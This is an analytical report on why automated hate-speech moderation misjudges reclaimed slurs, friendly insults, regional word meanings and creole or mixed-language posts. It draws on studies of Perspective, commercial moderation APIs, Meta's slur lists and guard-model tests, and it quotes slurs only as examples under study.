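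Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, started with tweets by about 3,000 users who list non-binary pronouns in their profiles. They picked tweets that seemed to use a slur harmlessly but that the classifier Detoxify scored as highly toxic. They replaced the slurs with blanks to make 109 templates, then filled the blanks with eight different words, including "queer" and "dyke". Six transgender and non-binary annotators judged whether each text would be harmful if its author belonged to the group that the slur targets, and whether it would be harmful if the author did not. The annotators also noted whether the wording showed that the author belonged to the group.

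The large language models did worst on texts with such wording, scoring an F1 of 0.24 or less, although the wording should help a model because members of the group are much less likely to mean harm. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flagged texts that are harmful with the share of harmful texts that the model flags. When few texts are harmful, false alarms lower it quickly. Suppose that 5 texts in 100 are harmful and a model flags all 5, along with 30 of the 95 harmless ones. It has judged 70 texts correctly and missed no harmful ones, but its F1 is only 0.25. The low scores therefore suggest many false alarms for each harmful text caught, but they don't give the false-positive rate. The test was also harder than ordinary moderation, because Dorn and colleagues chose tweets that an existing classifier had found toxic.

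Chance and colleagues measured more directly how well a classifier's scores match judgments of a post when its author is or isn't a member of the targeted group. They collected 100 posts for each of three slurs: the n-word, an anti-gay slur and "bitch". They asked annotators from the targeted groups whether they would want a moderation model to report each post as hate speech if its author belonged to the group, and whether they would if the author did not. The researchers then compared the share who answered "yes" with Perspective's score for attacks on identity, treating that score as a probability. For the n-word, the average gap was 0.42 if the author was a member of the group and 0.14 if not, so Perspective scored these posts roughly as Black annotators would if outsiders had written them. For the anti-gay slur the gaps were almost the same (0.31 for members and 0.30 for outsiders),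 and for "bitch" the scores fitted members slightly better (0.18 against 0.22).

Telling models who the author is helped only a little when Dorn and colleagues included this information in their prompts and asked the models to reason about it step by step. Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026), in *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, trained a model to guess whether an author belonged to the LGBTQ+ community, and combined what it had learned with a second model that looked for reclaimed slurs in Italian and Spanish. The combination did about as well as a strong model that did not use the guess. Even if the method worked, a platform would have to infer its users' race or sexuality to apply it. Chance and colleagues oppose this because it supports surveillance. A record of users' sexuality could also be dangerous in countries that punish homosexuality.

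### Insults between friends

People also insult each other to show closeness, which linguists call mock impoliteness. In one tweet that Dorn and colleagues turned into a template, someone who had been to six drag events in a week says they need a break and orders "you cross dressers" not to talk to them. Friends would take this as a joke about a tiring week, but the same words shouted at strangers outside a drag bar would be harassment. The meaning depends on the relationship between author and audience, so knowing who the author is is not enough.

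*Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?* (Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes, 2021) drew on earlier linguistic research finding that LGBTQ people use mock impoliteness to cope with hostility. It warned that tools for measuring toxicity could work against their own purpose if they ignored this function. Dorn and colleagues recount the study's best-known result, that the Perspective system gave higher toxicity scores to tweets by contestants on the television show *RuPaul's Drag Race* than to tweets by white nationalists.

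The result is better evidence of what the score measures than of how many posts a platform would wrongly remove. White nationalists can argue for racial separation in polite language, and many of their tweets may be about other subjects. A score that responds mainly to rude words will therefore rate a drag queen teasing a friend as more toxic than those tweets. Perspective may also have changed in the years since.

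Mock impoliteness is also difficult to test. HateCheck leaves out anything that depends on the rest of a conversation. It also leaves out humour, because the campaigners and researchers Röttger and colleagues consulted did not agree on which jokes are hateful. Platforms have some of the missing information, such as whether two people follow each other, how they have talked before, and whether the person addressed joked back or blocked the author. None of this proves that an insult is friendly, since bullies often know their victims and claim to be joking, but a classifier that receives only a single post can't use any of it.

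### What commercial services flag

In *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues tested whether the moderation services that companies offer to other websites have these faults. In 2024 they sent over five million queries to Perspective and to services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The texts were all in English and came from four labelled datasets.

The services flagged too much when abuse was explicit and too little when hate was implicit. On HateXplain, a dataset of short posts with much explicit abuse, they flagged between 41.1% (OpenAI) and 76.8% (Google) of the harmless posts. On ToxiGen, a largely machine-written dataset of implicit hate, Perspective flagged only 1.2% of the harmless texts but missed 75.4% of the hateful ones. Both results are consistent with a system that relies on particular words. When the researchers estimated how much each word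 contributed to the false alarms, both spellings of the n-word were among the five strongest contributors for OpenAI's service on HateXplain.

Two of the researchers also read a sample of 928 harmless texts that the services had flagged and recorded the probable causes. Reclaimed language made up 10% of the causes for OpenAI, 6% for Amazon, 4% for Microsoft and 0% for Google and Perspective. For every service, a neutral mention of a group was a more common cause, at 6% to 27%. On these figures, reclaimed slurs are a minor source of false alarms, although the study's abstract lists them among the content that the services over-moderate.

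A low percentage here does not mean that a service is good at recognising reclaimed slurs. It could flag every one and still have a low percentage if the datasets contain few of them, which may be why Perspective has 0% in this count after failing most of HateCheck's cases. The two readers attributed 23% of Perspective's false alarms to other slurs in harmless texts. Some of those may have been reclaimed uses, which the readers could not recognise because they, too, could not see who had written the texts.

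Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service for Perspective, the tool that appears in most of this research. Jigsaw cites advances in AI and lower demand for a separate tool of this kind, and it will not help customers move to another one. The figures for Perspective remain useful as evidence of what happens when a system judges slurs without knowing who wrote them, but they can't be used to estimate how often its replacements will err.

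### Words that are slurs only in some places

In the United States, "fag" is a slur for a gay man, while in Britain it is also an everyday word for a cigarette. Chance and colleagues collected a post that calls smoking 20 of them at once "insanity". Perspective's score for it was 0.70 higher than the share of annotators who would have reported it. The other words in this post make the meaning clear, but often a moderation system also needs information about where the author lives or which dialect the post is in.

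Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, handles such differences with separate slur lists for each "market". A market is a combination of countries and languages or dialects, such as the Spanish-speaking countries of southern South America. Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Post*, last updated in June 2023, explains how a word gets onto a list. A regional team studies how people use the word locally, using news articles and academic research, and assesses at least 50 posts that contain it. Policy staff then check the word against Meta's definition of a slur. Finally, the public policy and communications teams consider local culture and government regulation. Meta reviews the lists once a year and asks civil society groups for suggestions.

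Fifty posts is a small sample for a word with several meanings. If half of all uses were insulting, a random sample of 50 would typically contain between 36% and 64% insulting uses. Meta gives no minimum share of insulting uses that would make a word a slur. A sample from one month also cannot show how the word will be used a year later.

Once a word is on a list, Meta sends posts to reviewers based on language and country, usually giving more weight to language. If a post contains a word from another market's list, software highlights it for the reviewer. The rules allow slurs when people discuss or condemn them, apply them to themselves, or use them in an explicitly positive way. But if the context is unclear, reviewers tend to treat the post as a violation. This works badly for friends who use slurs with each other, because they rarely explain that they mean them in a friendly way.

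Two decisions by the Oversight Board, a body that Meta set up to hear appeals, show how the lists work in practice. Meta must follow the Board's rulings on individual posts but not its general recommendations. The Board chooses which cases it hears, so its decisions can show how errors happen but not how often.

#### An Arabic post about reclaiming slurs

The Oversight Board's *Reclaiming Arabic words* (2022) concerns an Instagram account about queer life in Arab culture. In November 2021 it published a series of pictures, each showing an Arabic word that people use to insult effeminate men. The caption, in Arabic and English, stated that the author did not condone the words and wanted to reclaim their power. Five moderators reviewed the post in turn:

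| Review | What prompted it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A user reported nudity or sexual activity | The post stayed up |
| 2 | A user reported sexual solicitation | The moderator removed it as hate speech |
| 3 | The author appealed | The moderator restored it |
| 4 | A user reported hate speech | The moderator removed it again |
| 5 | The author appealed again | The moderator upheld the removal |

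The author then appealed to the Board. Before the Board took up the case, a Meta employee happened to notice the removal and sent the post to an internal team, which restored it. The Board pointed out that this is less likely to happen with posts that are not in English or that come from groups with few members on Meta's staff.

All five moderators in this case were fluent in Arabic, and the caption explained the author's purpose, yet three of them removed the post. Meta could not explain why, because it does not require moderators to record their reasons. The Board suspected that Meta's instructions to moderators contributed to the mistake, because they existed only in English and often relied on the structure of American English. It recommended translating them into Modern Standard Arabic. Meta refused, saying that all its reviewers read English and that translations would lag behind its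 frequently changing rules.

The case also led Meta to re-examine one of the words, *zamel*. After the Board selected the case, Meta took the word off its general Arabic list but left it on the list for the Maghreb, in north-west Africa. The Board could not establish how the two lists interact, in particular whether Meta removes a word everywhere or only in the market where it is a slur.

#### A Kenyan word that changed its meaning

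The Oversight Board's *Comment on Kenyan Politics Using a Designated Slur* deals with *tugeges*, a word from a Kikuyu verb meaning to stare in puzzlement. During Kenya's 2022 election, people widely used it for Kikuyu voters who they thought had not considered the consequences of their vote. In January 2024 Meta added it to the slur list for its Swahili markets as an insult to the intelligence of Kikuyu people. But many Kenyans were coming to use it for uncritical political followers of any ethnic group.

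In February 2025, a Facebook user commented that a politician's statement was meant for "tugeges", referring to his supporters. Meta's software detected the word and deleted the comment, and the user received a strike, a formal mark against the account. The user appealed, but a human moderator upheld the removal. In June, the Oversight Board asked Meta why the word was on its list of slurs. Meta reviewed the word again, removed it from the list in July and restored the comment on 23 July, five months after the user posted it.

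Human review could not easily correct the software in this case, because the moderator was applying the same list. A slur list records a judgement about a word at one moment, and that judgement applies to every later decision until someone re-examines the entry. Meta's yearly review began only after the Board's questions had led the company to remove the word from the list.

Meta had reasons to be strict. Violence after a Kenyan election killed 1,200 people in 2008, and hate speech between ethnic groups was among the causes. In January 2025, the company cut back automatic removal of hateful posts in most countries but kept it in Kenya ahead of the 2027 election. Kenya's official commission on ethnic relations had called *tugeges* hurtful and dehumanising in June 2024, though it did not propose a ban. The Board accepted that some uses of the word attack people for their ethnicity, but objected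 to treating all of them that way. It found that the word no longer qualified as a slur by February 2025, and arguably did not in January 2024 either.

### Can members of the group decide?

Having members of the targeted group label reclaimed slurs could help if outsiders misread them, but this assumes that members will largely agree. Chance and colleagues tested that assumption with annotators recruited through three organisations for people in AI research: Black in AI, Queer in AI and Women in ML. Six people annotated the posts with the n-word, six those with the anti-gay slur and nine those with "bitch". For each post, they answered the two questions about reporting and others, such as whether the slur was derogatory and whom it was aimed at.

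The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Researchers usually regard 0.8 as high. The average alpha across all the questions was 0.15 for the anti-gay slur, 0.06 for the n-word and 0.21 for "bitch".

These averages include an optional question about secondary context, on which there was almost no agreement. The questions that matter most for moderation did better, though not by much:

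| Question | Anti-gay slur | N-word | "Bitch" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the use derogatory? | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Report it if the author is a member of the group? | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Report it if the author is an outsider? | 0.24 | −0.06 | 0.25 |

Alpha can also be low when annotators mostly agree, if nearly all of them give the same answer. Suppose 95% of all answers are "report". Two annotators answering at random in those proportions would disagree on only 9.5% of posts (2 × 0.95 × 0.05). Real annotators who disagree that often have an alpha of 0, even though they agree on more than 90% of posts. Something like this may explain the alpha of −0.06 for the n-word, if most annotators wanted to report almost any use of it by outsiders.

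Interviews with seven of the annotators showed that some of the disagreement came from their personal backgrounds. One trans interviewee did not feel entitled to the anti-gay slur, which they saw as a word for cisgender gay men to reclaim. Whether this person counts as a member of the group depends on how the group is defined. Others had grown up outside the United States, where people used the English words differently or had slurs of their own. Chance and colleagues conclude that belonging to a group does not by itself make someone's labels reliable. A platform that takes a majority vote among six members would be imposing the view of one part of the community on the rest.

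These numbers are weaker evidence against the remedy than they appear. The 21 participants received no training and came from a narrow professional circle, and the researchers say the results do not generalise. No outsiders labelled the same posts, so the study can't show whether members agree less than outsiders do, or whether their labels are worse. The annotators also saw only the text. Two of them interpreted a tweet about wanting a "lemonade moment" in opposite ways because only one thought of Beyoncé, whose album *Lemonade* it may refer to. Replacing them with outsiders would not supply the missing context.

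Members also know context that outsiders and classifiers often miss. Perspective gave a high score to a post that, according to Chance and colleagues, paraphrases a song by the rapper Noname, but most of the annotators would not have reported it. On average, the annotators also judged posts differently depending on the supposed author, a distinction the classifiers fail to make.

Whether more annotators would help depends on why they disagree. If the differences were random, averaging would cancel most of them. A standard formula for the reliability of *k* people's averaged ratings is *k*α ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)α). With an alpha of 0.17, reliability is 0.55 for six people and 0.80 for twenty. But Chance and colleagues believe that the differences are mostly real and rooted in people's lives. If so, twenty annotators would give a more precise measure of how divided a community is, but the platform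 would still have to decide what to do with a post that 40% of the community wants removed.

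## Why models miss or misread harm in creoles, pidgins and mixed languages

Moderation software could at least identify the language of most of the slurs and insults discussed so far. With a post in Singlish or Nigerian Pidgin, errors can begin earlier, while the software is preparing the text for a classifier to score. It may guess the language, standardise the spelling, split the words into smaller units and translate the result. Developers designed most of these steps for standard languages, and a mistake at one step carries over to the next.

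### Identifying the language

Nigerian Pidgin is hard for language-identification tools to tell from English because the two share so much vocabulary. *Language ID in the Wild* (2020) gives some examples. "Abeg, you fit help me?" ("please, can you help me?") is easy to tell from English, but "Born August 28, 1991" is the same in both. "He don accuse her family say dem inflate di value" means "He *has* accused her family of inflating the value", but a system that treats it as English may read *don* as "don't" and get the opposite meaning.

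English is also far more common than Pidgin, which makes the confusion worse. For *NAIJAHATE*, Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues (2024) collected 2.2 billion tweets by users in Nigeria, of which 77% were in English and 7% in Pidgin. Suppose a tool recognises 90% of Pidgin tweets and mislabels 5% of English ones as Pidgin. Out of 1,000 of these tweets, it would correctly label 63 as Pidgin and wrongly add about 39 English ones. A developer who trained a Pidgin classifier on the tweets labelled Pidgin would be using data that was 38% English.

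Tools also confuse pidgins with each other. *AfroLID* (2022), a tool that identifies African languages, labelled Cameroonian Pidgin as Nigerian 7% of the time. *CamSpokenNLI* (2026) argues that Nigerian data cannot stand in for Cameroonian Pidgin, which draws more on French and on Cameroon's own languages. Cameroonian Pidgin also typically marks an ongoing action with *di*, while Nigerian Pidgin uses *dey*. In the Nigerian sentence about the family, *di* means "the".

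Software also has trouble identifying the language of mixed-language posts. For *Think Outside the Data*, Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha (2025) interviewed 22 experts who build language tools or detect harmful content in Tamil, Swahili, Maghrebi Arabic or Quechua. The experts said that software for collecting posts often labels romanised or mixed text as English because it is in Latin letters. They also said that identification tools confuse Tamil-English text with Kannada-English or Telugu-English text, because the three Indian languages share many word roots. The interviews contain no error rates, but Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues (2025) describe the same difficulty in *AfriHate*. While building hate-speech datasets in 15 African languages, they found existing tools so unreliable on social media that they trained their own, and they still had to ask annotators to mark any tweet in the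 wrong language.

### Spelling and splitting words

Software often standardises spelling before analysing a text, for instance by turning "baaaad" into "bad". This assumes that the language has a standard spelling. West African Pidgin was mainly a spoken language until the BBC launched a Pidgin news site in 2017, according to *Does Generative AI speak Nigerian-Pidgin?* (2024). Singlish writers also play with spelling. In one comment in *LionGuard*, the writer complains that data scientists at their company "earn 1.5 times of moi celery", where "moi celery" means "my salary". A spelling corrector would leave "celery" alone, because it is a correctly spelled English word.

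A Tamil researcher told Shahid and colleagues that standardising spellings can hide abuse. *Amma* means "mother" and *ama* means "yes", but people stretch both into *aammaa*, either to agree enthusiastically or to disguise "mother" in a sexist insult. Software that changes *aammaa* to *ama* when the writer meant *amma* can miss the insult. Another common step, stemming, reduces words to their roots, so "beautify" and "beautiful" both become "beauty". The same researcher said that stemming can turn *mulaicchu* ("nipples"), which appears in sexual harassment, into a root meaning "sprout", which a classifier then ignores. Newer language models usually skip stemming, so this error mostly affects older systems.

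Language models split text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. A common method starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the pair that occurs together most often in the training text, until the vocabulary reaches a set size. Frequent English words become single tokens, while words from less common languages stay in pieces, sometimes with breaks in the middle of a meaningful part. The Quechua word *rimanqakuma* ("they will definitely speak") consists of *rima-* for speaking, *-nqa* for the future and *-kuma* for emphasis. A Quechua linguist told Shahid and colleagues that models did much better with a tokeniser designed around such parts.

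Shahid and colleagues did not measure how much harm goes undetected because tokenisers split words badly. Their argument also fits Quechua better than Nigerian Pidgin, which expresses much of its grammar in short separate words such as *don* and *dey*. Even when a tokeniser keeps *don* whole, the model can still misread it if the word appeared mostly in English text in its training data.

### Shared spellings and translation

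Some errors come from words whose meaning differs between languages or regions. Tonneau and colleagues found that a classifier trained on American data gave very high hate scores to tweets containing a Hausa greeting that means "How are you", because one word of the greeting is spelled like an American slur for Jews. The same model trained on Nigerian tweets did not make this mistake. Even within Nigeria, *aboki* means "friend" in the north but can be an insult in the south. Muhammad and colleagues searched for abusive Hausa tweets by keyword, but most of the results in their first trial were harmless because of words like this.

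A harmless word or phrase can also become code for hatred. A Tanzanian professor told Shahid and colleagues that people used the Swahili word *madoadoa* ("spots") to incite violence around Kenya's 2007 election. By the 2022 election, they had switched to a popular song lyric meaning "I am not told what to do". A classifier trained on posts from the earlier election would not have learned to associate that lyric with incitement.

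Developers who lack training examples in a language sometimes machine-translate them from another language. Interviewees complained that Google Translate tended to produce an outdated form of Sheng, a Kenyan mixture of Swahili and English, and that companies relied on Bible translations and colonial-era texts for Quechua. Classifiers trained on such material learn little about how people insult each other online today.

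Translating each post into English before scoring it would have a similar weakness, and even a correct translation can remove an insult. *Mallam* is a Hausa word for "teacher" and a term of respect in northern Nigeria, but Tonneau and colleagues list it as a slur because people in the south use it to disparage northerners. The English word "teacher" would give the classifier no sign of this.

### Three Singlish posts

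*LionGuard* describes a classifier of the same name that two researchers at GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, built for Singlish. They compared it with OpenAI's moderation service, Perspective and Meta's guard model Llama Guard. The table shows how the four systems did on three of their examples:

| Post | Category | LionGuard | OpenAI | Perspective | Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
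| Mocks other forum users as "CECA dogs" | Hateful | Caught | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| "AMDK whoreshipping starts yang at some sec skools" | Toxic | Caught | No such category | Missed | No such category |
| "Many PRs especially Malaysians rejected citizenship, these are the leeches" | Hateful | Missed | Caught | Missed | Caught |

CECA is a trade agreement between Singapore and India, and its initials have become a slur for Indian people. "Dogs" is an insult in any kind of English, but a system can't detect that the insult is about nationality, and therefore hateful, without the meaning of CECA. The writer who uses *AMDK*, a sarcastic reference to the supposed superiority of white people, is complaining that Singaporeans learn to worship white people early. *Yang* means "young" and "sec skools" are secondary schools. The only local term in the last post is "PRs", for permanent residents.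 "Leeches" is ordinary English, and two of the general systems did better than LionGuard on this post.

The researchers chose these posts as illustrations, so the posts can't show how often each system fails. The paper measures that on thousands of comments from a Singaporean forum and Reddit. At a threshold of 0.5, LionGuard caught 81% of the unsafe comments and OpenAI's service caught 56%. LionGuard was less precise, since 37% of the comments it flagged were safe, compared with 26% for OpenAI's.

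The test favoured LionGuard because the labels it counted as correct came from the same three language models that had labelled LionGuard's training comments. The models' prompt explained terms such as *ceca* and *amdk*, and the researchers kept only comments on which all three models agreed. Human labels might not have provided a clear standard either. Singaporean crowdworkers labelled 11,997 of the comments as safe or unsafe, three to each comment, and all three agreed on only 52.9% of them.

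The researchers had rejected a fourth language model, Llama 2, as a labeller because it flagged almost everything as harmful. In a test on 200 difficult texts, 143 unsafe and 57 safe, it flagged every unsafe text but also about 53 of the safe ones, so its precision (the share of flagged texts that really were unsafe) was only 0.730. One harmless comment mentioned always travelling with *po chai* pills, a Chinese remedy for an upset stomach. Llama 2 described these as possible sexual enhancement drugs and labelled *ya loh*, which roughly means "yeah, right", as a mild profanity. It also labelled the complaint about "celery" as toxic. Llama 2 dates from 2023, but its answers show how a model can misread unfamiliar words as signs of harm.

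### A random sample of Nigerian tweets

Test sets built by searching for abuse contain far more of it than social media does, so Tonneau and colleagues also tested classifiers on ordinary tweets. They started from known Nigerian users and followed mentions of other users with a profile location in Nigeria until no new ones turned up. They found 2.8 million accounts this way, drew 30,000 of their tweets at random, and had three Nigerian annotators label each one. Only 49 (0.16%) were hateful.

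They also built a curated test set of about 2,000 tweets that various classifiers had scored highly, half of which were hateful. The table compares results on the two sets using average precision. To calculate it, one ranks the tweets by score and, at each hateful tweet, records the share of tweets up to and including that one that are hateful. The average of these shares is 100% if every hateful tweet ranks above every non-hateful one.

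| System | Labelled examples used in training | Curated tweets | Random tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | None for this task | 60.3% | 3.1% |
| Perspective | Jigsaw's own | 60.2% | 4.3% |
| XLM-T | American (HateXplain) | 51.8% | 0.6% |
| XLM-T | Nigerian | 84.5% | 22.5% |
| NaijaXLM-T | Nigerian | 89.3% | 33.7% |
| BERTweet | Nigerian | 88.5% | 34.0% |

The main reason for the drop is that hate is so rare. Suppose a classifier catches 80% of hateful posts and wrongly flags 5% of the others. In a typical English hate-speech dataset, where 31% of posts are hateful, 88% of the posts it flags will be hateful. At the rate found on Nigerian Twitter, only about 2.5% will be. The classifier recognises hate equally well in both cases, but harmless posts are so common on Nigerian Twitter that the 5% it wrongly flags far outnumber the hateful posts it catches.

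The random sample contained only 49 hateful tweets, so its results are imprecise. The comparison also somewhat disadvantages Perspective, which scores toxicity in general, not just hate. Tweets that were offensive but not hateful were ten times as common as hateful ones in the sample, and Perspective could correctly rank them as highly toxic. Most of the tweets were in English, so the figures describe Nigerian Twitter as a whole better than they describe Pidgin.

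Comparing the two versions of XLM-T is more informative, because only the labelled examples differ. Nigerian examples raised the model's average precision from 0.6% to 22.5%. NaijaXLM-T is a closely related model with extra training on unlabelled Nigerian tweets, and that training seems to have improved results further. But BERTweet, which was trained on general English tweets, did just as well. On this evidence, labels from local people are essential, while a language model built specially for the country helps but can be replaced.

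#### What human review would cost

At every threshold, even the best Nigerian models either missed at least half of the hateful tweets, or at least half of the tweets they flagged were not hateful. Tonneau and colleagues therefore consider automatic removal undesirable. They estimated how much hate people would find by reviewing the highest-scoring tweets instead. Nigerian users posted about 920,000 tweets a day in 2023. Reviewing the top 1% (9,200 tweets) would find 60% of the hateful ones, and reviewing the top 10% (92,000) would find 76%.

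If 0.16% of tweets were hateful, there would be roughly 1,500 hateful tweets a day. Reviewers would find about 900 of them in the first 9,200 tweets they checked, or one in ten, but only about 240 more in the next 82,800, or one in 350. If each review took a minute, checking 9,200 tweets a day would take 19 people working eight-hour days, and checking all 92,000 would take about 190. Tonneau and colleagues think a small team could manage 9,200 tweets a day, but the 40% of hateful tweets they missed would stay up unless users reported them.

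### Other African and Southeast Asian languages

Muhammad and colleagues tested models on tweets that native speakers had labelled as hateful, abusive or neutral, and scored each model by its average F1 across the three labels. The best model, trained on all 15 languages together, averaged 0.78 across languages but scored only 0.69 on Nigerian Pidgin. Only Algerian Arabic had a lower score. Pidgin had 7,416 training tweets, more than any other language except Swahili, so a shortage of labelled examples can't easily explain its low score.

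Showing GPT-4o 20 labelled examples raised its average score across the languages by about nine points, but its score on Pidgin stayed at about 0.66. Part of the difficulty may be telling hate from ordinary abuse. In one run, GPT-4o had an F1 of 0.77 for neutral Pidgin tweets and 0.57 each for hateful and abusive ones.

For Yorùbá, the problem was a lack of examples. Its dataset contains only 150 hateful tweets, and a model trained on it scored 0.07 for hate, though it did well on the other two labels. GPT-4o scored 0.53. All these scores would probably be lower on ordinary tweets, because Muhammad and colleagues found their tweets largely by searching for abusive words and controversial topics. They advise against using models built on the data to remove posts automatically.

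*SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) adapted the HateCheck tests to Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese, and also used an earlier set of tests for Singlish, Malay, Mandarin and Tamil. OpenAI's o3 was the best of 12 models in all eight languages, with F1 scores from 0.80 for Thai to 0.89 for Indonesian. On Singlish, the models scored between 0.64 and 0.83, and o3 did no better than it did on Mandarin, even though Singlish is based on English. The models handled threats and slurs well but often flagged posts that quoted hateful statements to condemn them.

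Ng and colleagues then trained nine of the models further on labelled hate speech. They had no Singlish examples, so they used English ones from HateXplain and from Waseem and Hovy's collection. Seven of the nine models still improved on Singlish, whereas training on HateXplain worked very badly in the Nigerian case. The difference may come from the Singlish tests, which are short, artificial sentences translated from English templates. Many express hate in the same ways as English posts do, and the tests contain far more hate than a random sample would. Success on them is therefore weak evidence that American examples would be enough for real Singlish posts.

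The tests for the four new languages also contain almost no code-switching. Ng and colleagues asked translators to keep mostly to one language, although they describe mixing languages as a common way to evade moderation. They suggest that code-switching helps explain the low scores for Tagalog, which Filipinos often mix with English, but the tests include too little of it to show this.

### Who can get the data

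Limited access to posts is a serious constraint on labelling them locally. Interviewees told Shahid and colleagues that X, Meta and Reddit had restricted the tools researchers use to collect posts, and that TikTok offered research access only in the United States and Europe. Some had stopped studying online harm in their regions, while others were collecting posts by hand or asking people to donate WhatsApp messages. Muhammad and colleagues gathered their African tweets before Twitter ended free academic access.

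Shahid and colleagues argue that more data would not be enough, because companies prefer large models meant to work in every language to tools designed around the grammar of one. They trace this preference to colonial attitudes as well as profit, though employees of technology companies also told them that large models spare people some distressing moderation work. The experiments only partly support their technical claim. When the GovTech researchers built classifiers on top of different language models, a general-purpose model did far better than SingBERT, a model trained on Singlish. But GovTech's classifier still needed a glossary of Singlish terms to produce its labels, and someone with local knowledge had to write it.

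### Caribbean creoles

There seems to be little or no published research on how well moderation systems detect hate speech in Jamaican, Haitian or other Caribbean creoles. According to *KréyoLID From Language Identification Towards Language Mining* (2025), language identification work has paid more attention to Haitian Creole than to other French-based creoles, which are mostly covered only by tools that identify a hundred or more languages. For Jamaican Creole, *JamPatoisNLI* tests whether models can tell when one sentence follows from another or contradicts it, but it does not test whether they can detect harm.

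Testing Jamaican Creole would be complicated because its speakers use a range of forms, some much closer to English than others. *JamPatoisNLI* gives three versions of "I'm eating the food that they gave me". The first is identical to the English, the second is "Me a eat di food weh dem gi mi", and the third, furthest from English, is "Me a nyam di bickle weh dem gi mi". A classifier trained on English might handle the second and fail on the third, where even the words for "eat" and "food" are different. A single score for Jamaican Creole would therefore depend heavily on which forms the test contained. The Nigerian results can't replace such a test if data from Nigerian Pidgin does not carry over even to the pidgin of neighbouring Cameroon.

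## How language models and guard models judge dialect and mixed text

Tests from 2025 and 2026 only partly support the idea that language models cope better with dialects and mixed languages than the classifiers discussed so far. The idea is plausible because language models are trained on far more text, much of it informal, while many of those classifiers learned from a single set of labelled posts. GPT-4.1 rates a sentence much the same when only its dialect changes, but its ratings often differ from people's. In Arabic and romanised Hindi, guard models are little better than chance at telling implicit hate from similar but harmless text. Several models also miss much more harm in Bangla when it is written in Latin letters.

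### The same sentence in 60 varieties

In *Dialectal Toxicity Detection*, Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos (2025) tested whether language models rate a sentence alike in different dialects. They took 380 English sentences that people had already rated for harmful intent on a scale from 1 to 5. The sentences came from ToxiGen, a dataset of mostly implicit hate. They made versions in 60 varieties belonging to ten clusters, such as Arabic, English, Finnish and Kurdish. Nearly all the versions came from machine translation or from software that rewrites standard text in a dialect. For the one exception, a Bengali variety, a speaker from Dhaka retold the sentences aloud and software transcribed them.

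Five models then rated every version from 1 (neutral) to 5 (threats, incitement or severe hate). They were GPT-4.1 and four smaller models that anyone can download. To measure dialect consistency, the researchers compared a model's rating of a sentence in each dialect with its rating in the cluster's main variety, usually the standard one. For one sentence and *m* dialects, the typical difference is:

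D = √[ (1/*m*) × sum of (rating in dialect − rating in main variety)² ]

The consistency score for the cluster is:

consistency = 1 − (average of D over all sentences ÷ 4)

The 4 is the largest difference possible on a five-point scale. Suppose a model rates a sentence 2 in the standard variety and 2, 2, 3 and 4 in four dialects. The differences are 0, 0, 1 and 2, and the average of their squares is 1.25, so D is about 1.12. A model that behaved like this on every sentence would have a consistency of 72%. The overall score is the average across the ten clusters. Agreement with people is calculated the same way, with the human rating in place of the rating in the standard variety.

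| Model | Dialect consistency | Agreement with people | Sentences behind the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90.8% | 57.2% | 380 |
| Mistral NeMo | 87.9% | 68.6% | 61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.3% | 62.0% | 324 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83.2% | 64.1% | 13 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 83.1% | 62.7% | 380 |

GPT-4.1 had the highest dialect consistency and the lowest agreement with people. Its ratings typically differed by about 0.4 points between dialects but were about 1.7 points away from the human ratings. Dialect consistency measures only how much a model's ratings change between dialects, so a model that rated every sentence 1 would be perfectly consistent even if people disagreed with most of its ratings.

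Consistency scores can be misleading because a model that misses the same hate in every variety of a language still counts as consistent. GPT-4.1 scored 93.0% for consistency across the two Sotho varieties, higher than its 88.3% across English dialects. But Sotho was also one of the two clusters in which all five models most often lowered their ratings of sentences they had rated toxic in English.

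The rating scale probably explains more of the models' low agreement with people than dialect does. People rated harmful intent, but the prompt reserved levels 4 and 5 for explicit hate speech, strong language, threats and incitement. A model that followed the prompt closely would give a politely worded hateful sentence a 3 at most, even if people had given it a 5. GPT-4.1 may have come last partly because it followed the prompt most closely. Agreement was also poor within the English cluster, where the best model, Gemma, had an average F1 of 36.0% across the five levels.

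However, Gemma's consistency score is based on too few sentences to be useful. Faisal and colleagues could use a sentence only if the model returned a valid rating in all 60 varieties, which Gemma did for just 13.

When a model rated a sentence 4 or 5 in standard English, it gave the version in another language or dialect a lower rating about half the time, and much more often in Sotho and Kurdish. Some of this is unavoidable, since a rating of 5 can only go down. Ratings of 1 can likewise only go up, yet GPT-4.1 raised its ratings of harmless sentences less than 10% of the time in most varieties, so its errors lean towards missing harm. Qwen2.5 erred in both directions, and raised its ratings of up to 59% of harmless sentences in Sotho.

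Bad translation could have removed some of the hate from the sentences. This seems unlikely for Bengali, because two bilingual annotators gave 100 translated sentences an average of 2.46 and 100 English ones an average of 2.51. Nobody repeated this check for Sotho or Kurdish, and the Kurdish translations scored lowest on an automatic measure of quality.

### Disinformation in 50 English dialects

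The largest test of English dialects concerns disinformation, not abuse. In *DIA-HARM*, Lucas, Murtagh and colleagues (2026) tested 16 systems that decide whether a news item or social media post is real or fake. They used software to rewrite items from nine existing datasets into 50 dialects, including Jamaican, Nigerian and Singaporean English, by applying grammatical rules, which produced a collection of about 195,000 items. In their example, the claim that cold weather causes the flu becomes "cold weather gi yuh flu" in Jamaican Creole.

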